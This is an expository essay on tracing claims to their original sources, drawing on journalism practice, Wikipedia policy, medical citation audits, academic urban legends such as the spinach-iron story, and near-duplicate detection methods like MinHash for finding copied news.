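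Newsrooms often want two sources before they print a sensitive claim. The Associated Press generally requires more than one when the sources are anonymous, but in rare cases accepts one authoritative source who has very detailed information. A second source strengthens a claim only to the extent that it is independent of the first.

Reporters can also confirm the wrong thing. In October 1972 the *Washington Post* reported that Hugh Sloan, a former treasurer of President Nixon's re-election campaign, had told a grand jury that the president's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, controlled a secret fund. The reporters, Carl Bernstein and Bob Woodward, thought they had several confirmations, but one came from a Justice Department lawyer who had misunderstood Bernstein's instruction to hang up before a count of ten if the story was wrong. Haldeman did have authority over the fund, but the paper was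 wrong to attribute the claim to Sloan's grand jury testimony, because nobody had asked Sloan about it there.

Genealogists classify a record separately from the information in it. A death certificate is an original record, and the doctor who fills in the cause of death may know it first-hand, but the son who gives his mother's birthplace is repeating what the family told him. A clerk's later transcript of her baptism entry is a derivative record, yet it may be better evidence of where she was born. Similarly, Marlbeck's filing is the original source of the lender's loss estimate, but if it quotes a forecast of house prices, someone else made that forecast. An assistant therefore has to trace each claim separately and can't stop just because it has reached an official document.

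### Tracing as a habit for ordinary readers

Mike Caulfield, who teaches people to check what they see online, reduced the work to four steps that take a minute or two. *SIFT (The Four Moves)* (Caulfield, 2019) tells readers to stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotes and media to their original context. The approach grew out of Stanford research on professional fact-checkers, who leave an unfamiliar page to see what others say about it.

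Finding better coverage and tracing a claim to its source are separate moves because they answer different questions. If the Save the Koalas Foundation announces that koalas are extinct, the reader mostly wants to know whether that is true, so Caulfield suggests ignoring the announcement and looking for the best reporting or the expert consensus. Tracing is for cases where the version the reader sees may leave something out, such as a clipped video or a news story about a research paper that may not support the headline.

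Tracing a claim to its source avoids the mistake that Caulfield, in *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, calls "fact-checking the mailman", which is checking the credentials of whoever passed the claim on. Someone who receives a flyer about oil profits doesn't ask whether the mail carrier has a background in economics. Caulfield thinks most people who share news on social media now play the mail carrier's role. During three days of the October 2023 crisis in Israel and Gaza, posts on the subject from the six most-followed news organisations on Twitter drew 112 million views, while those from seven accounts with no traditional presence outside the platform drew 1.6 billion, almost all for unsourced information.

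Caulfield has also written the method into a prompt for AI models, now called Deep Background. Caulfield's *projects* page dates the prompt to March 2025. The full text, in *SIFT Toolbox for Claude Released*, instructs the model to rate evidence from 1 to 5. Original documents and official records get 5, scholarly research 3 to 4, and second-hand accounts such as memoirs 2 to 3. For a photograph, the model should link as directly as possible to the original version. When sources conflict, it should put primary sources ahead of secondary ones "if meaning clear".

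Caulfield ran the prompt on nearly 1,000 examples, checked every line of output for about 150, and found it more accurate than the alternatives, but gives no error rates. The scores are cruder than the historians' method. The prompt gives official records a 5, which is far too high for Marlbeck's own forecast of its losses. But it also tells the model to consider each source's biases, so a model that follows all its instructions might avoid this mistake.

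Caulfield's draft of SIFT for the AI era ends with "Track it down", which means opening the cited pages and checking that the assistant has represented them accurately. *SIFT for AI* describes a classroom exercise in which students looked into a report that chocolate improves memory. Google's AI Mode linked to a news page about the study, and students had to follow a second link to reach the journal article. The article's highlights mentioned flavanols, which are compounds found in cocoa, but did not mention chocolate. Caulfield says that assistants very often link to intermediate pages like the news page. No one has yet run a trial of the new version, and Caulfield wants someone to test it.

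### The case for secondary sources

Under Wikipedia's no original research policy, articles should rest mainly on reliable secondary sources. Editors may cite a primary source only for plain descriptive facts that any educated person could check against it. Any interpretation has to come from a published secondary source.

In the policy's example, one editor writes that the United Nations exists to maintain peace, *but* that there have been 160 wars since its creation. Another writes that there have been *only* 160. Both use the same facts but imply opposite conclusions, neither of which appears in the sources. Someone with enough genuine documents can build almost any story this way, with an accurate citation for every fact.

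Originals are also easy to misread. A reader may not be able to tell whether Marlbeck's $41 million covers one year or the whole life of the loans, or whether it allows for the houses the lender can repossess. A competent financial journalist knows which footnote to read and may know that Marlbeck's last three estimates were too low. Wikipedia cannot assume that its editors know this, since anyone can edit most articles and readers seldom know who wrote a sentence. Its policy therefore leaves interpretation to authors whose work has had some outside checking.

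Medicine has an even stronger reason to prefer secondary sources. Rush University's *Types of Sources* classifies medical literature by its distance from the original research, so a report of a trial is primary and a review of many trials is secondary. Wikipedia's medical guideline, *Identifying reliable sources (medicine)*, recommends reviews, textbooks and statements from expert bodies, and includes the advice "Cite reviews, don't write them." Wiki Education, which trains students to edit Wikipedia, warns them against citing nearly all other papers in medical journals, including those by top researchers.

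Suppose twenty teams test a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of finding a benefit by luck. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. If one team finds a benefit and an assistant traces a headline to its trial, the assistant will find the true origin and quote it accurately but still mislead the user. A *systematic review* uses a stated method to search for all the relevant studies, so it would include the other nineteen if their results were available.

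A single study can also miss a real benefit. From 1972 onwards, researchers reported trials of a cheap course of steroids for women about to give birth prematurely. Most of the early trials were inconclusive on their own, and nobody published a systematic review until 1989. Taken together, the trials indicated that the treatment cut the babies' odds of dying by 30 to 50%. Tracing could not have found that result in any one paper, because it came from combining the trials.

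Reviews still depend on the studies they include. In 2021 Jack Lawrence, a student in London, examined the data behind an Egyptian study that reported far fewer deaths among Covid patients who took the drug ivermectin. He found duplicate patient records, and the site that hosted the study withdrew it. By then several reviews had included its results. Andrew Hill, who led one of them, reanalysed the evidence with colleagues and found no survival benefit once they had removed the suspect and weaker trials. The reviewers had combined the studies properly, but someone still had to check the original data.

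### Which conflicts are real

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing where a claim began with what the evidence as a whole shows. The first requires the original source, while the second requires someone who has compared the evidence. Wikipedia's policy reflects this distinction by treating a primary source as generally the best source for its own contents, even ahead of a summary. An editor who writes that Marlbeck told its regulator to expect a $41 million loss should cite the filing, but needs an analyst's published conclusion to write that the lender is in danger of collapse.

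The medical rule is also compatible with tracing, because a review is the original source of its own combined estimate. An assistant that says steroids cut the odds of death by 30 to 50% should link to the review that calculated the range, not to a newspaper's account of it or to one of the trials.

Rules can still conflict when a new trial contradicts an older review. Caulfield's rule about contradictions, applied literally, favours the trial because it is primary, while a rule that ranks reviews above single studies favours the review. Neither rule is always right, so the assistant has to look at the size and quality of both the trial and the review. A trial with more patients than all its predecessors combined may well outweigh the review, but a small trial with a surprising result probably doesn't.

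Wikipedia's ban on interpretation also conflicts with what historians do, mainly because different people are reading the sources. How far the ban should apply to an assistant depends on how well it reads filings and trial reports, which developers can test. Better reading weakens the argument about misunderstood footnotes but doesn't address the one about the 160 wars, because an assistant that understands every document perfectly can still pick an unrepresentative set.

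Wikipedia can leave a topic out until reliable secondary sources appear, but a person who asks about a filing published this morning wants an answer today, even if nobody has reviewed its claims. An assistant can do what historians do and report the figure as an estimate by Marlbeck, the lender, rather than as a fact.

A preference for primary sources can also favour institutions that publish their own records over the people those institutions affect. If the lender Marlbeck states in a filing that borrowers received fair warning before losing their homes, and a local reporter finds thirty who did not, the reporter's article is the original source of the contrary evidence. An assistant that cites official bodies over local news would miss that evidence, even if it traced Marlbeck's claim correctly.

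## Audits of human citation: what happens when nobody checks the source

Researchers are supposed to read the papers they cite. Some audits test this by comparing the cited papers with the statements they are meant to support. Others follow a single claim back through everyone who repeated it.

### When the cited paper does not support the statement

In these audits, a "quotation" is any statement with a reference attached, whether or not it uses the source's words. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way and that 8.0% contained a major error, which usually means that the source did not support the claim at all. One early audit found papers that described immediate memory as intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited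 sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A typical minor error was "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Ten years earlier, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) had put the total error rate at 25.4%, and the rate of major errors at 11.9%. The difference comes from how errors were counted, not from authors becoming more careful. Many audits counted errors per reference, but a paper cites each of its references 1.56 times on average. If 100 references support 156 statements and 25 of the statements are wrong, the rate is 25% per reference and 16% per statement. Recalculated per statement, the 2015 sample gives 17.0%, and the error rate shows no trend in papers published from 1984 to 2022. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) made a similar correction and got 14.5%.

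The correction may go too far. Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of statements in 22 of their studies, and the error rate in those was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% in the other 24. The true rate could therefore be nearer one in five than one in six.

Eighteen of the studies also counted *secondary quotations*, in which an author cites a review for a finding that comes from an earlier paper. These made up 5.3% of quotations. Many auditors treat them as errors because readers won't find the claim in its original form in the review, and the researchers who produced the data get no credit. Citing a review for its own combined estimate is not an error of this kind.

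One cause of these errors is that authors copy references from one another. *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*, an online collection of academic legends, describes a test that uses shared errors to detect copying, as manuscript editors do. E. O. Wilson's *Sociobiology* (1975) had one word wrong in the title of an article. Of 148 later papers that cited both the book and the article, 23% had the same error. Another team guessed from repeated misprints that up to 80% of authors had not read a paper they cited. That guess goes well beyond the evidence, because someone can read a paper and still copy the reference from another bibliography.

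Warnings about inaccurate citation do not seem to prevent it. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, reports that Ole Bjørn Rekdal looked up authors who had quoted Katherine Frost Bruner, a former editorial assistant at the American Psychological Association, on the importance of accurate references. He found that most of them had misquoted her.

### How selective citation builds authority

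A paper can describe every source correctly and still mislead by leaving out the ones that disagree. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied a claim about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. The claim was that beta-amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Greenberg collected the 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that addressed the claim, and mapped the 675 citations attached to their statements about it. A second investigator checked 17% of the papers, including all those with experimental data.

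The claim rested mainly on four experimental papers, all from one laboratory, and two of the four probably reported mostly the same data. Six other experimental papers weakened or contradicted it. In three of those, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected fibres and the other seven had five or fewer, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. Nobody published a rebuttal of the six critical papers. Two of the six came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers, and its members never cited one of them again.

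Greenberg calls the next step *amplification*, in which authors support a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636. Many were to reviews, or to experiments on animals and cell cultures in which researchers assumed the claim about patients was true.

To measure the effect, Greenberg counted citation paths, the routes a reader could take by following references. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A through B to C. The network had about 220,000 paths, though the total is large partly because one extra citation in a dense network can create thousands. Four reviews by a single research group were on 95% of the paths, compared with only 8% for four randomly chosen papers.

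Some citations also misstated what the source had found. One of the critical papers found no beta-amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three reviews cited it as confirmation. Another laboratory suggested that beta-amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited this as proof that the deposits came before other damage, though no new experiment had shown this.

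Greenberg then ran a simulation in which authors who cited supportive results also cited the critical ones available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers joined the top authorities in the network, as ranked by a method related to those search engines use. So selective citation was enough to explain why these papers had so little influence. This doesn't show that authors hid them deliberately, because no review mentioned the critical results and many authors may never have heard of them.

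A simple rule of tracing claims to their origin handles this case poorly. A reader who followed the supportive citations far enough would have reached a real experiment with supportive data, but would still have missed the other six papers. Preferring reviews would have been no better, unless one of them had been systematic.

Other researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 72 papers about removing tumours that have spread to the lungs, in which a paper that questioned the operation received only two citations.

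Papers on water often begin by stating that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) investigated both figures in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*. They collected 3,693 documents and found that only about 1.5% of those cited for the figures contained original data. For the crop figure, about 40% of citation paths ended at a document that did not contain the number, and another 40% ended at one that gave the number without data or a source.

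The earliest source with data that Puy and colleagues could find for the 40% was a forecast of how much of the world's *grain* would need irrigation by the year 2000. The most cited authority is Aquastat, a United Nations database. Its grain figures cover 47 countries, none of them in Europe or the Americas, and it has not updated them since 1995. When Puy and colleagues did the calculation with all the data they could find, irrigation's share was 18–50% for the main grains and 45–90% for water. Both familiar figures fall within these ranges, so they may be roughly right, but nobody has good grounds for stating them so precisely.

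### Where exaggeration enters health news

A news story about a study can usually be traced to a university press release, and from there to the researchers' paper. Comparing the three versions shows where a claim changed.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and 668 related news stories, with the papers they described. They looked for more direct advice than the paper gave, stronger claims of cause and effect, and conclusions about humans that went beyond those the paper drew from animals, cells or simulations. For example, if the paper reported that wine drinkers had higher cancer rates, a release stating that wine increases the risk of cancer counted as exaggerated. Each set of documents took three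 to four hours to code.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated, if the release did | News that exaggerated, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

If reporters had added most of the exaggeration themselves, the last two columns would be similar. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that seven in ten of the news stories that overstated a cause followed a press release that had already done so. The share was about six in seven for stories that overstated conclusions about humans.

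The comparison does not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration. Press officers and reporters may each be tempted to exaggerate the same findings, and a reporter may have heard the stronger version from the scientist in an interview. Sumner and colleagues also point out that papers themselves can exaggerate, which their method would miss.

Universities gained little extra news coverage by exaggerating. Of the press releases that overstated a causal claim, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

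Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with British research from 2014 and 2015. A related before-and-after comparison, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that the link between releases and news was still strong in those years. The share of releases that overstated a cause fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first study had attracted wide publicity. The samples were small, so this drop could have been a natural fluctuation. Exaggeration in the news fell by less, and that drop was not statistically significant.

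An assistant tracing a health story needs to go past the university's press release to the paper, where the finding originated. On each measure, at least a third of releases went beyond what the paper reported. An assistant may stop at the release because it comes from the institution that did the research and is easier to read than the paper.

### Spinach and the missing decimal point

Many people think spinach is unusually rich in iron. Many others have heard that this is a mistake, because a nineteenth-century chemist misplaced a decimal point and made the iron content ten times too high. Rekdal's article "Academic urban legends" (2014) is about this second story. skybrian quotes the article at length in a post on the forum Tildes, *Academic urban legends about spinach and iron*.

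| Year | Version of the story | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Arnold Bender, a nutrition professor, writes that the fame of spinach "appears" to rest on a misplaced decimal point. He names a chemist, von Wolff, and the years 1870 and 1937 | No publication |
| 1981 | Terence Hamblin, a cancer researcher, states in the *British Medical Journal* that German chemists discovered the error in the 1930s | None |
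| 2006 | A BBC web page blames figures that "Dr E von Wolf" published in 1870 | None |
| 2009 | Wikipedia's article on Popeye repeats this and dates the discovery to 1937 | The BBC page |

Rekdal thinks the decisive moment came when Hamblin stated as fact what Bender had qualified with "appears", giving the claim the authority of a leading medical journal. Later writers copied the story from one another, so it seemed to have many independent sources. A newsletter for anaesthetists cited a supermarket as its source.

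Mike Sutton, a criminologist, told the story in a lecture in December 2009 and went looking for a reference the next day. In *Spinach, Iron and Popeye* (2010), he writes that he expected the search to take about half an hour. After weeks, he could trace the story no further back than Hamblin's article, which had 13 references but none for the decimal point. Hamblin replied by email that he could not remember where the story came from. Sutton concluded that Hamblin had invented it.

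That was wrong too. Mielewczik and Moll (2016), in *Spinach in Blunderland*, report that Sutton later found Bender's versions from the 1970s and accepted that Hamblin was not the originator. Later copies of the story mention von Wolff, 1870 and 1937. Hamblin mentioned none of these, so whoever added them must have had another source, and Bender's letter has all three. Later writers had combined two versions of the story.

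According to *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*, Hamblin agreed that he might have taken the story from *Reader's Digest*, but Rekdal found that the magazine published it eight years after Hamblin did. The same collection reports that Joachim Dagg found a real decimal error in the iron figures for beans. Dagg theorizes that someone remembered the error but attached it to the wrong vegetable. This is plausible, but it depends on guessing what a scientist misremembered decades ago.

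The decimal point could not have started the belief in any case. Mielewczik and Moll found an 1846 analysis of the iron in spinach and an 1852 encyclopaedia entry that called it rich in iron, both well before 1870. Sutton had missed such sources partly because many were in German or French.

The claim about Popeye was easier to check. Hamblin had linked Popeye's love of spinach to its supposed iron content, but in a comic strip that Sutton found, Popeye recommends spinach for its vitamin A. Anyone who had looked at the early strips could have seen that the iron story was doubtful.

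The legend is wrong about how spinach got its reputation, but right that spinach is a poor remedy for iron deficiency. A serving of boiled spinach contains more iron than a hamburger, according to figures Sutton quotes, but the body absorbs only a fraction of it.

### False confirmation through Wikipedia

Wikipedia's Popeye article cited a source that someone else had written, but sometimes a newspaper copies an unsourced claim from Wikipedia, and a Wikipedia editor then cites the newspaper article as evidence for it. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this loop "citogenesis" in 2011.

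Eric Randall described one case in the *New Yorker* in 2014. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a student, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". Breves had made the name up as a joke. It later appeared in British newspapers and a university press book, and the Wikipedia article eventually cited a 2010 *Telegraph* story as proof. The story did use the name, but it was not independent evidence because the newspaper had taken the name from Wikipedia.

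Wikipedia keeps dated versions of its articles, which makes this kind of loop easier to detect than most. If a statement was in the article before its cited source came out, the editor cannot have got it from that source. The source might still be independent of the article, so the next step is to look for the claim in anything published before the edit. Randall reported that a search for "Brazilian aardvark" found no earlier uses.

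Once enough people call the coati a Brazilian aardvark, it really is "also known as" one. Most claims, such as how much money a lender will lose, don't become true by being repeated.

### How common are these failures, and do they matter?

These case studies cannot show how often a widely repeated claim lacks evidence. People investigated the spinach story because it looked doubtful, and a collection of legends leaves out the claims that turned out to be true. Greenberg accepts that many much-repeated claims in medicine rest on good data. To find out how often claims fail, someone would have to trace a random sample of well-known ones to their sources.

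The quotation audits are closer to a fair sample because Baethge and Jergas left out studies of how authors had cited one particular paper, which auditors might have picked because people often misquote it. But a wrong reference does not make a statement false, and they found little firm evidence about how much harm quotation errors do. In one earlier study, 21% of wrong quotations were highly important to the message of the paper that contained them, 74% were of intermediate importance and 5% were negligible.

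The error rates give a rough idea of when tracing is worthwhile. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a search finds the origin 80% of the time and the origin is right 90% of the time. If 8% of cited statements in medical papers seriously misrepresent their source, checking one is worthwhile when a mistake would be about 20 times as bad as having to do the search. In the 2011 sample, 39% of news stories about correlations overstated the paper's claim. At that rate, a mistake would only have to be four times as bad. This treats every overstatement as a wrong answer, which is too harsh, but it suggests that an assistant with limited time should trace health news before it checks the references in a medical journal.

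## Text analysis: finding copies and working out which came first

Sumner and colleagues needed three to four hours to compare each press release with the research paper and the news stories about it. Nobody can do that for every page an assistant retrieves, but *near-duplicate detection* software needs only a fraction of a second to find articles that share most of their wording. Search engines use it to avoid listing the same text twice, and AI developers use it to remove repeated text from training data. It is good at finding copies but bad at finding rewrites, and it does not show which article came first.

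### Measuring shared wording

Suppose the finance website had kept the agency's sentence about Marlbeck and changed only the figure. The agency wrote "Marlbeck expects to lose $41 million on bad loans", and the website has "$14 million". The software cuts each sentence into overlapping runs of words, called *shingles*. With three words to a shingle, each sentence gives seven:

| Agency | Finance website | Shared |
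|---|---|---|
| Marlbeck expects to | Marlbeck expects to | yes |
| expects to lose | expects to lose | yes |
| to lose $41 | to lose $14 | no |
| lose $41 million | lose $14 million | no |
| $41 million on | $14 million on | no |
| million on bad | million on bad | yes |
| on bad loans | on bad loans | yes |

*Jaccard similarity*, or *J*, is the number of shingles that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two texts together. Here the sentences share four shingles, and each has three that the other lacks, so *J* is 4/10, or 0.4.

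Replacing one word changes three shingles. This lowers *J* a lot in a nine-word sentence but very little in a 400-word article, where *J* would still be about 0.985. The software would therefore treat an article with the wrong loss figure as an almost perfect copy. By contrast, "Bad loans will cost Marlbeck $41 million" has the right figure, but its similarity is 0 because it shares no three-word run with the agency's sentence.

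Shingle length also matters, because short shingles match by chance and long ones stop matching after light editing. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) compared five lengths from 3 to 15 on news articles and found that a length of 3 gave the best grouping.

### MinHash and banding

A collection of 200,000 articles contains about 20 billion pairs, far too many to compare shingle by shingle. *MinHash*, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder published in 1997, replaces each article with a short list of numbers.

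A hash function turns a piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The software applies one to every shingle in an article and keeps only the smallest number. The probability that two articles have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. In the Marlbeck example, each of the ten different shingles is equally likely to get the smallest number. The sentences match if that shingle is in both of them, like "on bad loans", but not if it is in only one, like "lose $14 million", which is only in the website's sentence. Four of the ten shingles are in both sentences, so the probability of a match is 0.4. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), a paper on a language model for the energy industry, gives the same result for random reorderings of the shingles and describes hash functions as a substitute that needs less computation.

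A single match is weak evidence, so the software repeats the step with, say, 64 hash functions. The share of the 64 numbers that match estimates *J*, with a standard error of about 0.06 when *J* is 0.5.

Comparing 20 billion pairs of lists would still be slow. *Banding* avoids most of the work. The software divides each list of 64 numbers into 16 bands of 4, and compares two articles only if all four numbers match in at least one band. With *b* bands of *r* numbers, the probability that a given band matches is *J*ʳ. The probability that every band fails to match is (1 − *J*ʳ)ᵇ, so

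probability that the software compares the pair = 1 − (1 − *J*ʳ)ᵇ

| Jaccard similarity | Probability with 16 bands of 4 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | over 0.999 |

Developers can move the curve by changing the number and size of the bands. With 8 bands of 8, the software would miss 87% of pairs with a similarity of 0.6. With 32 bands of 2, it would compare 95% of pairs with a similarity of only 0.3, although banding is meant to skip such pairs.

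*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web pages for training language models, used 16 bands of 4. (The paper gives the probability of picking out a pair with a similarity of 0.8 as 0.984, which is lower than its own formula gives.) Its developers calculated the exact similarity of each pair that banding picked out, and treated pairs at 0.8 or above as near-duplicates. They found 82,679 groups of near-duplicates among 1.08 million documents and kept one document from each group, which removed 10.6% of the documents.

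This last step is bad for tracing because the deleted documents may include the original source. El-Haj recommends keeping the links between originals, republications, quotations and revisions wherever a researcher can establish them.

The main alternative to MinHash is *SimHash*, which Moses Charikar introduced in 2002. It turns every word or phrase on a page into a string of ones and zeros, then keeps the more common digit at each position to make one fingerprint for the whole page. Similar pages have fingerprints that differ in only a few positions. Google researchers reported in 2007 that, for a collection of eight billion pages, it worked well to use 64-digit fingerprints and treat pages as near-copies if their fingerprints differed in at most three positions.

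### How much news is copied

Metales and colleagues used MinHash to measure copying in CC-News, a public archive of web news. They randomly sampled 200,000 English articles published between 2017 and 2019 by 6,877 outlets, and split the first 2,000 characters of each into five-word shingles. They then looked for pairs from different outlets with an estimated similarity of at least 0.6, and found that 37,705 articles (18.9%) had a near-copy at another outlet. These articles formed 12,243 copy chains, of which 7,550 had only two outlets and 165 had more than ten.

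The real share must be higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the archive. If an article had just one copy, that copy had roughly a 28% chance of being in the sample too.

Chains can group articles that have little in common, because if A resembles B and B resembles C, the software puts all three together. This seldom happened here. In chains of three or more articles, 98% of the articles were direct near-copies of the earliest one. Where it does happen, *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* suggests community detection, which can separate groups joined by only a few stray links.

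Metales and colleagues then took 150 of the linked pairs and classified the reason for each match:

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets ran the same agency story | 52 |
| Both outlets have the same owner and share content | 40 |
| One outlet licensed other content, such as a column | 22 |
| Both outlets reproduced the same press release | 8 |
| An aggregator republished the article | 1 |
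| False match | 27 |

All the false matches came from standard text such as login pages, paywall notices and report templates. After the researchers removed lines that appeared in at least 20 articles, 97% of the matches in this sample were real. An AI assistant drafted the labels, which is a weakness, but two of the researchers checked 100 pairs without seeing its answers and agreed with each other every time on whether a pair was connected.

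Agency stories account for fewer than half of the 123 real matches. A reader who knows that newspapers reprint agency stories could still mistake two papers with the same owner for separate sources.

To find out what the software misses, the researchers edited 200 articles the way a newspaper might, removing the agency credit and the first line and cutting the last 30%. The software linked 92% of the edited versions to their originals. The researchers also had three language models reword the same articles while keeping every fact, name and number. The software linked none of these 600 rewrites to their originals. The rewrites had a median similarity to the originals of about 0.05, compared with 0.81 for the edited versions.

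Older British studies suggest how much this matters. Clough, Gaizauskas and Piao (2002), in *METER*, studied how newspapers reuse stories from the Press Association, the national news agency. People classified 944 articles from nine daily papers by hand and judged that 300 derived wholly from agency copy and 438 partly, or 78% altogether. All nine papers subscribed to the agency and the articles were about court cases and show business, so the 78% is not an estimate for news in general. But in 2008 Justin Lewis, Andrew Williams and Bob Franklin found that most articles in British national newspapers relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public relations material.

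These shares are much higher than 18.9% partly because the British researchers counted rewritten stories. The CC-News figure measures copied wording, and the share of news that depends on someone else's reporting is probably several times larger.

### Finding rewrites by their names and numbers

A rewrite has new words but usually the same names, dates and amounts. Reporters who gather their own facts tend to come back with something extra, such as another witness. Metales and colleagues built a test on this difference. They list the names, numbers, dates and quotations in two reports of similar content, and calculate

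novelty = items found only in the later report / all items in the later report

If the novelty is below 0.4, they count the later report as a copy. Suppose the finance website's article mentions Marlbeck, its chief executive, the regulator, Tuesday and $14 million. Only the $14 million is missing from the agency's story, so the novelty is 1/5, or 0.2, and the article counts as a copy. A local reporter's article with ten items, six of them names and streets of borrowers that aren't in the agency's story, has a novelty of 0.6 and counts as separate.

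| Later report | Median novelty | Counted as a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4, a small language model | 0.21 | 91% |
| The same, with invented details added | 0.31 | 74% |
| Journalist's article from the same source | 0.57 | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 0.68 | 1% |

The test also detected 81% of rewrites by Llama 3.2 and 90% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it was not just detecting patterns specific to phi4's rewrites. It wrongly merged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

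The test recognised only 11 of the 63 articles that journalists had based on the same source as an earlier report. A journalist who rewrites an agency story usually adds something, perhaps the lender's share price or a remark from last year's annual meeting, which raises the novelty without adding any evidence about the bad loans. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would catch 30% of such articles, but would also merge 5% of the independent reports. The test is useful against machine rewriting, at least when the machine has kept the names and numbers, but it would have missed most of the dependence that the British researchers found by reading.

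Metales and colleagues tried comparing meaning with several *embedding* models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents what it is about. This did not solve the problem, because independent reports scored nearly as high as rewrites when they were about the same event. For the journalists' articles, plain shingles did best, because some journalists had kept long passages word for word. Given one article from the same source and one independent report, shingles ranked the pair correctly with a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for the tests based on names and 0.50 for guessing. All these articles scored well below the usual similarity threshold of 0.6, so a much lower threshold might work once the software knows that two articles concern the same event.

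None of these scores measures whether a retelling is faithful. "The minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" can contain the same names but have opposite meanings. In one of El-Haj's examples, a company expects its results to improve "if demand stabilises", but the English version says "as demand stabilises". That one-word change turns a condition into a forecast. After finding a copy, an assistant still has to read it alongside the original to check that the meaning is the same.

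### Which article came first

Jaccard similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show who copied whom. The novelty test treats the two reports differently, but whoever runs it must already know which came first, so finding the origin takes other evidence.

Publication dates are the obvious clue to which copy came first, but they are often missing or wrong. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions the false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. In September 2008, an article about the airline's real bankruptcy in 2002 resurfaced on a Florida newspaper's website without a date. Google's news software treated it as new, and the airline's shares lost about three quarters of their value before trading stopped.

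Accurate dates can mislead too. News agencies send their stories straight to newspapers, and a newspaper may publish a story online before anyone else does. In the CC-News chains, the earliest articles were most often on the sites of agencies such as Reuters, or on the sites of newspapers carrying Associated Press or Canadian Press stories. On the newspaper sites, the earliest page is already a copy. The first version may also be missing from the collection, since a sample of 28% of the archive has only about a 28% chance of including it, even if the story has forty copies.

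An agency credit is better evidence because it names the source, but editors often remove it. Metales and colleagues used software to pick 167 pairs of articles that seemed to report the same event, and only 5% of the pairs shared an agency or press release credit. When they read 40 of the pairs, both articles came from the same source in seven (18%). The sample is small, but it suggests that credits reveal only a minority of shared sources.

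Website owners can also mark a page with a *canonical link*, a line of code that identifies the address of the main version for search engines. If every newspaper that reprinted the Marlbeck story linked to the agency's page this way, tracing it would take one step. But Google (2023) treats the link only as a hint. Google's *Fix canonicalization issues* warns that hackers sometimes insert false canonical links. It also advises against using them for republished articles, because the pages around the articles often differ so much, and asks publishers to have their partners block search engines from the copies instead. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Details SEO Guidance For Content Syndication Partners* quotes a company representative, who says that Google's systems otherwise try to identify the original, but that this is harder when a prominent news organisation has republished it. Blocking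 removes the copies from the index, which helps an assistant find the original, but only if the original publisher asks for it and the partner complies.

Another clue is which report the others cite, though the most cited report may be one step removed from the origin. If forty newspapers write "according to the agency" and the agency mentions the filing once, the agency's story has forty citations and the filing has one. In Greenberg's network of muscle disease papers, counting citations would have led to reviews that contained no data.

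### Copying revealed by shared mistakes

Shared mistakes reveal copying between websites much as they do between manuscripts. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava turned this principle into a formula in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009). They illustrate it with five websites that list where five computer scientists work. Site 1 is right about all of them. Sites 4 and 5 copied from Site 3, and Site 5 made one more mistake.

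| Site | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIT | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | UC Irvine | Google |
| 2 | Berkeley | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | AT&T | Google |
| 3 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| 4 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| 5 | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |

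A majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because Site 3's errors count three times.

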